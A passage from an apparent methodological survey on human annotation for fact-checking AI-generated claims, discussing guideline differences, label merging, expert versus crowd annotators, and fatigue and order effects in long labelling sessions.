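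This makes the work predictable, but an annotator who finds support on the second page never sees a contradiction on the sixth. The three annotators also share any gap in the search, so their agreement doesn't show whether the query missed evidence. By contrast, Huang and colleagues require that no equally credible source contradict the sentence, which no search can fully establish. Min and colleagues set a time limit instead. A task usually contained three biographies and expired after two hours, which leaves about 70 seconds per claim at the average lengths they report.

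NotEnoughInfo therefore means only that up to ten pages from one search did not settle the claim. Just two claims had no pages at all, so annotators almost always chose this label after reading pages and finding no answer.

Niwa and colleagues made an exception for claims that something did not happen, such as the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. Agencies rarely state what they haven't announced. If none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, annotators labelled the claim Supported, recorded no link and noted in a comment that they had found no trace of the event.

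How much this silence proves depends on how likely the pages were to mention the event. Let $q$ be the probability that at least one page would mention it if it had happened. If it did not happen, the pages are certain to be silent about it. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that it did not happen by

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

The odds rise tenfold if $q$ is 0.9, as it might be for a national weather warning, but only by a factor of 1.4 if $q$ is 0.3, as it might be for a minor local decision. The rule treats both cases alike. It also treats opposite claims inconsistently. After the same fruitless search, it labels "the agency has not announced it" Supported, but labels "the agency has announced it" NotEnoughInfo instead of Refuted.

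### One claim under three guidelines

The response about Anna Berg, the invented nurse from the previous section, says that she closed her free clinic in Oslo because the city withdrew its grant. Suppose that Wikipedia gives the clinic's dates but doesn't mention the grant or why the clinic closed. A page in the city's archive, an approved source, gives the same dates and confirms that the city withdrew the grant, but doesn't explain the closure. A paywalled history journal has published a letter in which Berg writes that she closed the clinic because she was ill. Suppose also that the response says in a separate sentence that she never opened another clinic, and that no source mentions one.

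| Guideline | Closed the clinic because the city withdrew its grant | Never opened another clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Not-supported, because Wikipedia gives no reason | Not-supported, because Wikipedia is silent |
| Niwa and colleagues | NotEnoughInfo, because annotators cannot use paid pages | Supported, with no link |
| Huang and colleagues | Contradictory, because the letter gives another reason | Inconclusive, because no source addresses it |

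These differences change the score. The original sentence about the clinic yielded four claims: the opening, the closure, the withdrawal of the grant and the causal link. With Wikipedia alone, two of the four are Supported, so precision is 50%. The archive page also supports the withdrawal of the grant, so Niwa and colleagues' rules give 75%, or 100% if the unsettled causal link is left out. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, the whole sentence fails, even though its dates are correct.

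### Merging several labels into one

Niwa and colleagues used fixed rules to combine the three annotators' labels. A Supported or Refuted label overrode NotEnoughInfo, even if two annotators had chosen NotEnoughInfo, because it came with a passage as evidence. When Supported and Refuted conflicted, they used the majority label. They labeled a claim Unevaluable or Unclear only if all three annotators chose that label, so one Supported or Refuted label was enough to keep a claim that the other two annotators considered an opinion. The rules determined 98% of the accuracy labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

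Giving priority to verdicts works well when evidence is easy to overlook. Suppose one of the pages settles a claim, but each of the three annotators has a 60% chance of finding the passage. At least one will find it 94% of the time ($1 - 0.4^3$), while a majority will find it only 65% of the time.

The rule works badly when no page settles the claim and an annotator misreads one. In the Berg example, an annotator might read on the archive page that the city withdrew the grant, assume that this was why the clinic closed, and choose Supported. The final label is then Supported, even though the other two annotators read the page correctly. If each annotator independently makes this kind of mistake on 5% of undecidable claims, at least one will do so on about 14% of them ($1 - 0.95^3$). Under a majority vote, fewer than 1% of these claims would get a wrong verdict.

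Such mistakes are easy to find by rereading the recorded passage, but Niwa and colleagues checked only 50 claims this way. A claim that something did not happen may have no passage to reread. Read literally, the merging rule still lets one Supported label without evidence override two NotEnoughInfo labels, even though the rule gives verdicts priority because of their evidence.

Another option is to send every disagreement to a person. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, a human annotator saw the claim, the source material and the two competing labels, in random order and without the annotators' names, and could choose either label or assign a new one. The two original annotators were language models, but the same procedure would work for people. It would catch the lone misreading about Berg's clinic as long as the third reader was more careful, but it would require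 an extra judgment for each dispute.

The reliability of a merged label also depends on how the annotators reached it. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, estimated that a single annotator was right 78% of the time. When two annotators agreed, the expected accuracy rose to almost 92%. When they disagreed and a third broke the tie, it stayed at 78%, because one of the first two was right and the other wrong, so the result depended on the third. These estimates assume that all items are equally difficult, which the organisers acknowledge is not quite true. Publishing the individual labels beside the merged one lets users tell unanimous labels from contested ones.

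### Do better instructions improve the labels?

*Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* (2020) found that longer instructions made little difference. The researchers asked 204 crowd annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether eight fact-checks were relevant to the news headlines paired with them. All the pairs concerned immigration to the United States. Everyone read the same basic explanation and passed a comprehension test, which 56 other people failed. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to start work immediately, read written examples first, or see those examples with an infographic first.

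| Instructions | Annotators | Average correct out of 8 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic explanation | 69 | 4.72 | 0.23 |
| With written examples | 70 | 5.06 | 0.15 |
| With examples and an infographic | 65 | 5.14 | 0.16 |

Neither gain in accuracy was significant at the 5% level, and agreement was lower with the examples than without them, but confidence rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. In the two groups with examples, annotators also tended to be more confident about the pairs they more often got wrong, though eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

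The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. The published standard errors imply that the infographic group's gain could be anywhere from zero to about 0.85 of a question, or roughly ten percentage points. The questions may also have been a problem. Guessing would give four correct answers out of eight on average, and no group did much better. Three of the researchers set the answer key by discussing each pair at length and voting when they disagreed. On one pair, only 23% of the control group chose the official answer. Examples may not help much when the concept is this unclear.

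Clearer rules had a much larger effect in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), raising annotators' accuracy by 24 percentage points. A bonus for accurate work raised it by two points, and the effect of clearer rules was almost six times that of previous annotation experience. The two experiments are compatible because the 2020 experiment added examples to a vague concept, while the 2023 one changed the rules themselves. If this difference also matters for claim checking, a precise rule about half-truths would improve a guideline more than another page of examples.

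Practice rounds let researchers find missing rules. In *TofuEval* (2024), a study of machine-written dialogue summaries, annotators had to explain their judgments in writing. The researchers used these explanations to tell whether an annotator had reasoned badly or the guideline had a gap, and added clarifications where needed. After further training, kappa on three of the rated qualities rose from 0.1 to 0.3, which is still low. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students in political science divided citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. A third of the way through, four of them met to discuss contributions they had divided very differently. Their average WindowDiff, an error measure on which 0 means identical boundaries, then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Agreement also rose over Metropolitansky and Larson's practice rounds.

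These before-and-after comparisons had no group that skipped the discussion, so annotators might have improved through practice alone. They might also have learned to make the same mistakes, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Testing guidelines on language models avoids the practice effect, because a model can apply each version without having seen the others. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), models of the time always did worse with the original guidelines than with versions the researchers had refined over several rounds. Some of this advantage may arise because the study's human baselines also came from the refined guidelines.

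Refining a guideline is harder when researchers hire annotators through an outside company and can't talk to them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) collected comments from its internal annotators through weekly meetings and a chat channel, and used them to rewrite the guidelines and video tutorials for the external ones. The external annotators never sent feedback on the tutorials, so it is unclear how much the changes helped them.

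Two people can test a guideline with little effort by applying it to the same small set of claims before the main work begins. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 87.8% of 49 claims, and the researchers then let each of them work alone. With so few claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. Later, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model used as a judge, flagged 12 claims that one of the annotators had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model applying the category "overstated" more strictly to borderline cases. A trial between two colleagues who judge such cases alike may not reveal how strictly they apply the category.

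## Choosing and training annotators: experts and crowd workers

Many studies report that experts did the labelling, but "expert" can mean someone with practice in fact-checking, someone who knows the subject, or someone who knows the guideline. All three kinds of expertise are needed to check the claim that Anna Berg, the invented nurse, closed her Oslo clinic because the city withdrew its grant. When Wikipedia gives no reason for the closure, a practised fact-checker will think to try the city's archive. A historian of Norwegian health care may know that a journal has published Berg's letter, and can judge how far to trust it. An annotator who knows the guideline will notice that the archive page confirms that the city withdrew the grant, but not that this caused the closure.

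People often have one of these skills without the others. Which one matters most depends largely on how much of the evidence annotators have to find themselves.

### When the evidence comes with the claim

Annotators who receive the evidence along with the claim mainly need to read carefully and apply the guideline consistently. For *HAGRID*, for example, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions with relevant Wikipedia passages and had it write answers that cited them. Annotators then judged whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence. Each question came with fewer than three passages on average, and the answers mostly reused the passages' wording.

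For this work Kamalloo and colleagues hired four people whom they call specialists. All had annotated text for at least a year. The researchers interviewed them to check that they were fluent and efficient, then trained them specifically for the task. The researchers did not require subject knowledge or fact-checking experience, and the task hardly needed either. It still required patience, because judging support took three to five times as long as judging whether an answer was useful.

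Niwa and colleagues also hired general annotators, through a professional annotation company. All three were native speakers of Japanese living in Japan, and the paper describes no qualification test or subject requirement. Their task was harder than the one in *HAGRID* because each claim came with up to ten web pages. The list of approved domains meant they didn't have to decide which sites to trust, but they still had to understand the pages. Of the 85 questions, 24 were about medicine and health and 12 were about nuclear energy. A layperson may not realize that a technical passage settles a claim, and so choose NotEnoughInfo. Readers can't tell from the published labels how often a doctor or physicist would have reached a verdict.

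This arrangement gave each annotator plenty of time to learn the guideline, because each labelled all 1,952 claims in the original list. Crowd annotators often judge only one or two dozen items before leaving. However, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* found that experience matters less than clear rules.

Even people who know a guideline thoroughly may disagree. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) describes a trial of its guideline on ten examples, each labelled by two of the researchers who developed it. They found high agreement hard to reach, especially on how to split the text, which evidence to collect and whether that evidence supported the claim. They also had trouble picking out relevant passages from search results by eye.

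### When annotators have to search

Fact-checking experience helps annotators most with searching. Min and colleagues found their freelance fact-checkers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Because anyone can claim such expertise in a profile, they gave every candidate a two-hour qualification test. They report that the people they used were highly qualified.

Of the 30 Not-supported labels that Min and colleagues re-examined, three were wrong, typically because the evidence was missing from the subject's own Wikipedia article. One biography said that Zamfir Arbore had worked on the staff of *Românul*. The article on *Românul* mentioned this, but his own did not. In another case, two annotators disagreed over whether the cricketer Jack Leach was a left-handed batsman, because the answer was in a table on the page about the England team. Annotators can avoid these mistakes without knowing anything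 about Romanian journalism or cricket, as long as they think to check related pages.

Other disagreements depended more on the subject. Gerhard Fischer is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor. But according to the article's text, Alexander Graham Bell had built one decades earlier, and Min and colleagues concluded that Fischer had commercialised the device. An annotator who knows the history of the technology would be wary of the title. Such cases are probably too rare to justify hiring a specialist for each biography.

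### When the evidence is specialist literature

Huang and colleagues learned from a pilot that annotators checking research reports need expertise that closely matches each report's topic. Annotators were often slower and less accurate even when they specialised in a related area. For example, one PhD-level annotator who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models worked on a report about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it has looked up. Annotators who had stopped working on a topic also had trouble, because they no longer knew the latest papers.

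Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students because, in pilot audits, more senior researchers such as faculty had broad expertise but often paid less attention to fine detail. This was an impression from the pilot, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the work, which depends on checking particular figures and caveats in recent papers.

The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had to have published as a first author in their field and reviewed papers in it. They also completed a short calibration task to learn the label definitions, and received full payment only if they passed hidden items with known answers.

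To match people to reports, the researchers had each student choose two or three narrow topics and write six questions about them. Three AI research systems answered the questions, and the student picked the one report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. This is about as close a match as a study can arrange, but it probably gave the students easier reports than random selection would have. Even so, students working alone got only 60.8% of the hidden items right.

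Malaviya and colleagues used a similar design for ExpertQA, a 2024 dataset in which experts judged answers to questions they had written. The person who asked a specialist question usually knows what a good answer would contain and where to look for evidence. But a second person equally qualified to check the labels is hard to find, and Huang and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind typically rely on one or two experts per example. In their pilot, a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, so two such annotators can agree on nearly everything while adding little more information than one.

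### Crowds compared with professional fact-checkers

A large experiment on news articles suggests that a group of untrained people can come close to professional judgment. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from Facebook, whose algorithms had favoured articles that were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of these raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Everyone answered seven questions related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single rating.

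The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of articles, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, and 0.56 on political articles.

Allen and colleagues then compared the fact-checkers' average rating with that of politically balanced groups of crowd annotators who had seen the publisher. With eight people per article, the correlation was 0.58, not significantly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. With 22 people, it was significantly higher, at 0.66. People who had not seen the publisher did slightly worse.

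This comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because averaging three fact-checkers removes some of the noise in their individual ratings. If the three fact-checkers' ratings varied equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies one of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. By that estimate, the crowd did almost as well as a professional, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

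The crowd could also separate true articles from the rest. Given one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one without that majority, a group of 26 rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for the other 105. Crowds therefore did best on articles where relying on a single fact-checker would also have been fairly safe.

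### Traits that affect people's judgments

In Allen and colleagues' data, crowd workers who tended to reflect before answering, knew more about politics or preferred the Democratic Party agreed more closely with the fact-checkers. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) looked at such traits in more detail in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*. They first searched an existing dataset from 200 crowd annotators for patterns, then registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on new participants.

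The study used 180 political statements, 120 from the American site PolitiFact and 60 from ABC, an Australian fact-checker. Each participant judged 11 statements, including two for quality control. The researchers converted the participants' ratings and the professional verdicts to a scale of −1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true), so the difference between them could range from −2 to 2.

| Hypothesis tested | Result | Significant |
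|---|---|---|
| People overestimate truthfulness | Average error of +0.33 | Yes |
| People overrate speakers they like | Correlation of 0.25 | Yes |
| Confident people make larger errors | Regression coefficient of 0.06 | Yes |
| Believers in science make smaller errors | Coefficient of 0.07, so their errors were larger | Yes, in the opposite direction |
| People who trust politics make larger errors | Coefficient of −0.04 | No |
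| Reflective people make smaller errors | Coefficient of 0.02 | No |
| People's errors depend on whether a statement comes from their own party | No clear effect | No |

The general overestimate is the best supported of these findings, since the earlier dataset gave almost the same figure, 0.32. Its size depends on how the researchers matched the rating scales. For example, they placed PolitiFact's "barely true" in the middle category, and the overestimate would have been larger if they had counted it as false.

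The effects of individual traits are small. With a correlation of 0.25, liking the speaker accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's errors. Belief in science was related to error only when the analysis also included the other traits. Draws and colleagues suggest preferring people with moderate belief in science, but this result is weak evidence for rejecting anyone. Confidence was related to error with or without the other traits in the analysis, so researchers have better reason not to treat it as a sign of skill.

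The two experiments had conflicting results on reflection. Draws and colleagues note that many crowd annotators have seen the standard reflection test before, which makes it less informative. They also had far fewer participants than Allen and colleagues, and advise against using the test for screening because it tires people before they start annotating. Of the 2,742 people who began their task, 75% gave up, nearly all when they reached the first statement, after the opening questionnaires. Another 14% failed a quality check. The results describe only the 302 who finished, who may differ from crowd annotators in general.

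### What pooling removes

Pooling several people's judgments helps because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In Draws and colleagues' data, the average error varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.46. Across randomly chosen groups of ten, the standard deviation would be only about 0.15 ($0.46/\sqrt{10}$), but the groups would still overestimate truthfulness by 0.33 on average.

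A constant overestimate like this is fairly easy to correct. Allen and colleagues found that their crowd's ratings classified articles best when an article counted as true only if its average rating exceeded a cutoff slightly above the midpoint of the scale. A constant shift doesn't affect a correlation, so crowds can rank articles much as fact-checkers do and still rate them too favourably. Setting the cutoff requires some items with known answers, and no single cutoff works if the error differs between kinds of statement. Draws and colleagues' American participants, for example, overrated statements linked to the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 on average, but those linked to its rival, the Liberal Party, by only 0.08.

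Claim checkers usually combine labels by majority vote, which can make shared errors more harmful. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are straightforward, and each annotator labels them correctly 90% of the time. The other 20 mislead most people, so each annotator labels them correctly only 40% of the time. The claim about Berg's grant might be one of these, if most readers assume the withdrawal caused the closure.

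| Annotators voting | Correct on straightforward claims | Correct on misleading claims | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 86% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 15% | 83% |

With three annotators, for example, the majority is right on a straightforward claim with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$. Adding annotators soon makes the majority almost always right on these claims, but it also makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones. If the annotators were instead right 80% of the time on every claim, with independent errors, a vote of three would be right on 90% of claims and a vote of 25 on more than 99.9%. A researcher who knows only the average accuracy can't tell these two situations apart, so using it to predict the benefit of a vote is risky.

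Recruiting annotators with different backgrounds can reduce the errors they share. Allen and colleagues balanced their groups politically so that partisan errors would partly cancel. In claim checking, a practised fact-checker and a subject specialist may share fewer mistakes than two people with the same background, if neither defers to the other.

### From news stories to AI answers

Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, review research on crowds and argue that platforms could use them to find misinformation. Their argument is about social media, and only part of it applies to claims from AI answers.

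The most important difference is that crowd annotators in these experiments judged whether an article or a politician's statement was accurate, while claim checkers judge only whether a source supports a claim. Readers can often tell from general knowledge that a headline is dubious, but general knowledge rarely includes the year an obscure actor joined a television series, so 26 people who haven't looked it up are no better able to judge it than one.

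Checking claims against a provided source should be easier than judging news, because annotators can point to a passage and there is less room for political opinion. The professionals' poor agreement on news articles is therefore a bad guide to how well people agree about biographies. The warning about overestimation may still apply in another form if annotators accept a passage that resembles the claim without fully supporting it, but neither experiment tested this.

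Some of the biases also change, because a claim from a chatbot has no politician behind it for annotators to like or dislike, although they may trust or distrust AI in general. The answer's tone may bias them instead. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research by Hosking and colleagues in which the assertiveness of a model's answer skewed how many factual errors people perceived. Draws and colleagues recommend hiding a speaker's identity where possible. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to show annotators a neutrally worded claim without the original answer, but then they could not use the answer to resolve an unclear name or date.

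Large crowds also become impractical when one answer contains many claims. Responses in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark averaged 11.3 claims, so three annotators gave about 34 judgments on each. A crowd of 26 would have to give about 294, or 910 for an average ChatGPT biography from Min and colleagues' study, which has 35 claims. A judgment that takes minutes of searching is far more work than a glance at a headline, so the $0.90 or so per story that MIT News gives for Allen and colleagues' method is a poor guide to the price of checking claims.

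### Matching annotators to the work

Crowd annotators are easiest to justify when claims are short, the evidence is attached and a second or third opinion is cheap. They can also sort material before professionals see it, since they were good at ranking articles by accuracy. They are a poor choice for long searches, because many leave early and few stay long enough to learn the guideline.

For a benchmark with a fixed set of evidence, a few trained annotators who stay for the whole project are usually the better option. They can practise on the same examples, ask about unclear rules and apply the answers to thousands of later claims. But a small team's habits affect every label. If all three members of Niwa and colleagues' team interpreted "because" too loosely, the final labels would contain the same error.

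Experienced fact-checkers are worth the extra effort to recruit when annotators must find the evidence themselves, as in FActScore. Candidates for this work should be tested on some claims whose evidence is on an unexpected page, like the one about Arbore, because a test of reading alone would not show whether they can search.

Subject specialists are hardest to replace when sources conflict or when a technical distinction decides whether a sentence is true. They are also scarce, and a broad title such as "doctor" or "computer scientist" may hide a mismatch between expertise and topic as large as the one in Huang and colleagues' pilot. A project on mixed topics could have trained annotators label every claim first and send specialists only those they couldn't settle or understand. Annotators may still confidently misread a technical claim, so specialists should also check a random sample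 of the claims marked Supported.

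## Fatigue and order effects in long sessions

A small team that stays for a whole project has time to learn the guideline, but each member must make many judgments. Niwa and colleagues' three annotators each labelled 1,952 claims, which would take 65 hours at two minutes a claim. Huang and colleagues had experts check only 40 claims from each research report, and the work still took more than 400 hours, including several rounds of revision. Over that much work, annotators may get tired, drift from the guideline or let earlier answers influence later ones. The most detailed evidence on these effects comes from people who rate search results.

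### Ratings of search results at Bing

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed ratings that Microsoft collects to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Raters judged how good a web page was for a search query on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect, which the researchers converted to a 0 to 100 scale. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft audited their work. They earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

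A session ended when the rater took a break of more than an hour. Across several hundred thousand ratings, scores rose by an average of 1.09 points per hour of session, and consecutive scores became more alike. Each rating also took 0.16 seconds less than the one before, or 16 seconds less over 100 ratings if the trend holds. The statistical model accounted for differences between raters, so generous raters working longer would not alone explain the rise.

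Thomas and colleagues think fatigue is the most likely explanation. Pages came in random order, so their quality should not have improved during the session. Practice could explain why raters sped up, but there is no obvious reason it would make their scores higher and more uniform. Raters had to consider several qualities besides topic, such as expertise and whether a page suited the user's location, and a tired rater can save effort by assuming a page is adequate.

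Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that the interface may have made good scores easier to click. The pattern also reversed at night, when scores fell the longer people worked. If tiredness alone pushed raters towards good scores, the rise should have been at least as strong then. The researchers did not compare these ratings with correct answers, so they can't show that later ratings were less accurate. Microsoft's platform includes items with known answers, but the researchers used them only to study people who switched between tasks.

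Time of day affected scores more than an hour of work did. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 in the morning. The day of the week shifted scores by about a point up or down, in patterns that varied by country. American raters were more generous at weekends, while Spanish raters gave very low scores on Mondays. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so rating one at lunchtime and the other before dawn could reverse the comparison. In April 2021, one of Bing's scores, which normally varied by about 0.1 points, dropped by almost 1.5 nearly overnight. Most of the change came from a few countries where a religious festival had just begun, and the score recovered when Microsoft collected new ratings. The researchers suspect that tired or hungry raters caused the drop, but they can't prove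 it.

### The influence of earlier labels

Raters' first score in a session also affected their later scores, a form of anchoring. Thomas and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 ratings from almost 600 people and calculated how much more or less often each label appeared after a session began with that label.

| First label in the session | Change in how often the same label appeared later |
|---|---|
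| Bad | +9.19% |
| Fair | −6.90% |
| Good | +6.84% |
| Excellent | +4.65% |
| Perfect | +46.78% |

These are relative changes, so the figure for Perfect may represent few ratings if that label was rare. Matches with the first label became less common with each rating and levelled off some time after the tenth. If the matches occurred only because some sessions contained better pages than others, the tenth label would have matched the first as often as the second did. Raters may need several examples before they settle on how to use the scale.

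Thomas and colleagues review earlier experiments that found anchoring in both directions: a good start can make later items look better or worse, depending on the set-up. In one experiment, people who began with 20 high-quality documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than people who began with poor ones.

Scores also rose with familiarity, by an average of half a point each time raters saw a page from the same website. Niwa and colleagues' annotators took nearly a third of their cited pages from central government sites, so they had many chances to become familiar with those sites. Familiarity matters little when annotators use a list of approved sources, but it could matter more under Huang and colleagues' rules, where annotators compare the credibility of different sources.

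All of this is indirect evidence for fact-checking. A search rating is a graded opinion, and a shift of one point in 100 would change a verdict of Supported or Not-supported only in borderline cases, if at all. Claim checkers also have to find or read a particular passage, which may keep them more attentive or tire them sooner. It isn't clear which label a tired checker would favour. The easiest choice may be to accept a passage that looks about right when the evidence is attached, and to give up and choose NotEnoughInfo when annotators have to search for it.

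### Getting faster without getting worse

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) measured accuracy at each position in a short fact-checking session. Crowd annotators judged eight statements about COVID-19, searching the web for evidence on each. The accuracy score in the table is higher when ratings are closer to the professional verdict.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
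| Seconds per statement | 299 | 282 | 218 | 216 | 223 | 181 | 190 | 180 |
| Accuracy score | 0.63 | 0.618 | 0.657 | 0.611 | 0.614 | 0.569 | 0.639 | 0.655 |

Annotators spent 40% less time on the last statement than on the first and made about a third fewer searches, but they were no less accurate. The researchers concluded that the annotators had learned to do the task faster. Speeding up is therefore poor evidence of fatigue unless something else also changes, as happened at Bing.

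How long this learning takes seems to depend on the task. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), another crowd fact-checking study, time per statement levelled off after the fourth statement. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) puts the early phase at about 25 tweets and analyses only each person's first 50, partly because of possible signs of fatigue later on.

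Eight statements took about half an hour in total, so the table provides little evidence about the third hour of a working day. It also covers only the 100 people who finished, which leaves out anyone who quit because they were tired or bored.

### Long sessions of claim checking

No published study appears to have measured accuracy by position in a long claim-checking session. The most relevant account is the pilot for *DeepFact*, in which Huang and colleagues tried to verify research reports themselves before recruiting experts. They found that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the reports got longer and the number of decisions grew. They attributed the decline to the hundreds of decisions and the constant switching between contexts.

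The team reported this observation without accuracy figures, session lengths or the number of annotators, and didn't separate tiredness from other possible explanations. Longer reports may contain harder claims, and some annotators in the pilot were working outside their speciality. The observation was a good reason to design the main study carefully, but other teams can't use it to decide when annotators should stop for the day.

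*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a more specific limit, though it also relies on what annotators said. Five people annotated arguments that leave a premise unstated, and the original plan was for all of them to annotate the full dataset. Most found more than two hours a day excruciating, and they consistently reported that their work got worse after that point, so the team had to divide up the data.

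Quality can also change over weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean that they were labelling without much thought or that later batches contained longer runs of similar tweets. Speed was again a poor guide to quality, because the students sped up most while agreement was still stable.

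Agreement was more closely related to the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The gaps grew towards the end of the project, as coursework deadlines approached. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic pressure spread the work out and so lowered agreement, but the timing data can't separate the effects of the gaps, the pressure and boredom. Students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and comparing notes, even if the software hides their answers. The study measured agreement but not accuracy.

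### Missing rare errors

As models make fewer mistakes, annotators may get worse at noticing those that remain. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as screening luggage. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. No study of claim checking appears to have varied the error rate to test for this effect.

People overlook errors in machine-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), which checked whether machine-written sentences about veterans and displaced people followed a set of rules, annotators flagged 80% of planted errors across 109 reviews. The tasks differ too much for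 us to infer from this gap how the rarity of errors affects detection.

To see why the effect would matter, suppose annotators miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, but wrongly reject a constant 2% of correct claims.

| True errors per 1,000 claims | Share of errors missed | Errors found | Correct claims rejected | True precision | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 360 | 12 | 60% | 62.8% |
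| 100 | 20% | 80 | 18 | 90% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 40% | 12 | 20 | 98% | 96.8% |

Reported precision stays close to the true value throughout because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, but the labels on individual claims are less reliable. In the last row, 20 of the 32 rejected claims are correct, and raters marked eight incorrect claims as supported. An automatic checker that got every claim right would therefore disagree with the labels 28 times, and a researcher who trusted the labels would count each disagreement as the checker's mistake.

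Planting errors changes how often annotators encounter them. In Huang and colleagues' study, a quarter of the items had known answers and four fifths of those were unsupported, so planted errors made up about a fifth of the items the experts saw. If frequent errors keep people alert, planting them may have improved the labels on the ordinary claims, but the experts' success on planted errors may also overstate how well they would do on a report with few mistakes and no hidden test.

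### When later claims are also harder

Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning. Their annotators worked through each biography in order, so if their care changed over the course of a text, the effect would be mixed up with any real change in the model's accuracy.

Suppose that 10% of claims in the first half of a set of responses are wrong, and 20% in the second half. Annotators catch 90% of the errors in the first half but, as their attention fades, only 60% in the second. They will record error rates of 9% and 12%, an increase of only a third, when the true rate doubled. If tired annotators instead reject claims they can't quickly confirm, the increase will look larger than it is. Practice also affects the results, because someone who has already read the subject's Wikipedia page for the first few claims can find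 the evidence for later ones more easily.

Biases in human labels can affect the published score, and Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* that these biases also enter the datasets used to train automatic checkers. A checker trained on the labels in this example might become too lenient about the kinds of fact that usually come last in a biography, such as awards and deaths.

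The order of the responses can also distort comparisons between models. If annotators finish all of one model's responses before starting on another's, then practice, fatigue and the time of year all differ between the two. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing all the systems' results for labelling at the same time, and having people judge some items in more than one batch to see whether standards have shifted.

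### Changing the order without losing the context

A simple precaution is to give each annotator the material in a different order. In the first round of *WarBias*, 16 annotators worked through the same spreadsheet in the same order, so any fatigue would have affected the same items. For the second round, Makovska and colleagues built an application that varied the order. They also planted errors, added prompts to take a break, and concentrated on items that someone had already flagged, so comparing the two rounds can't isolate the effect of varying the order.

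With three annotators and three blocks of responses, a rotation is enough to put each block first, second and third once.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Block A | Block B | Block C |
| Annotator 2 | Block B | Block C | Block A |
| Annotator 3 | Block C | Block A | Block B |

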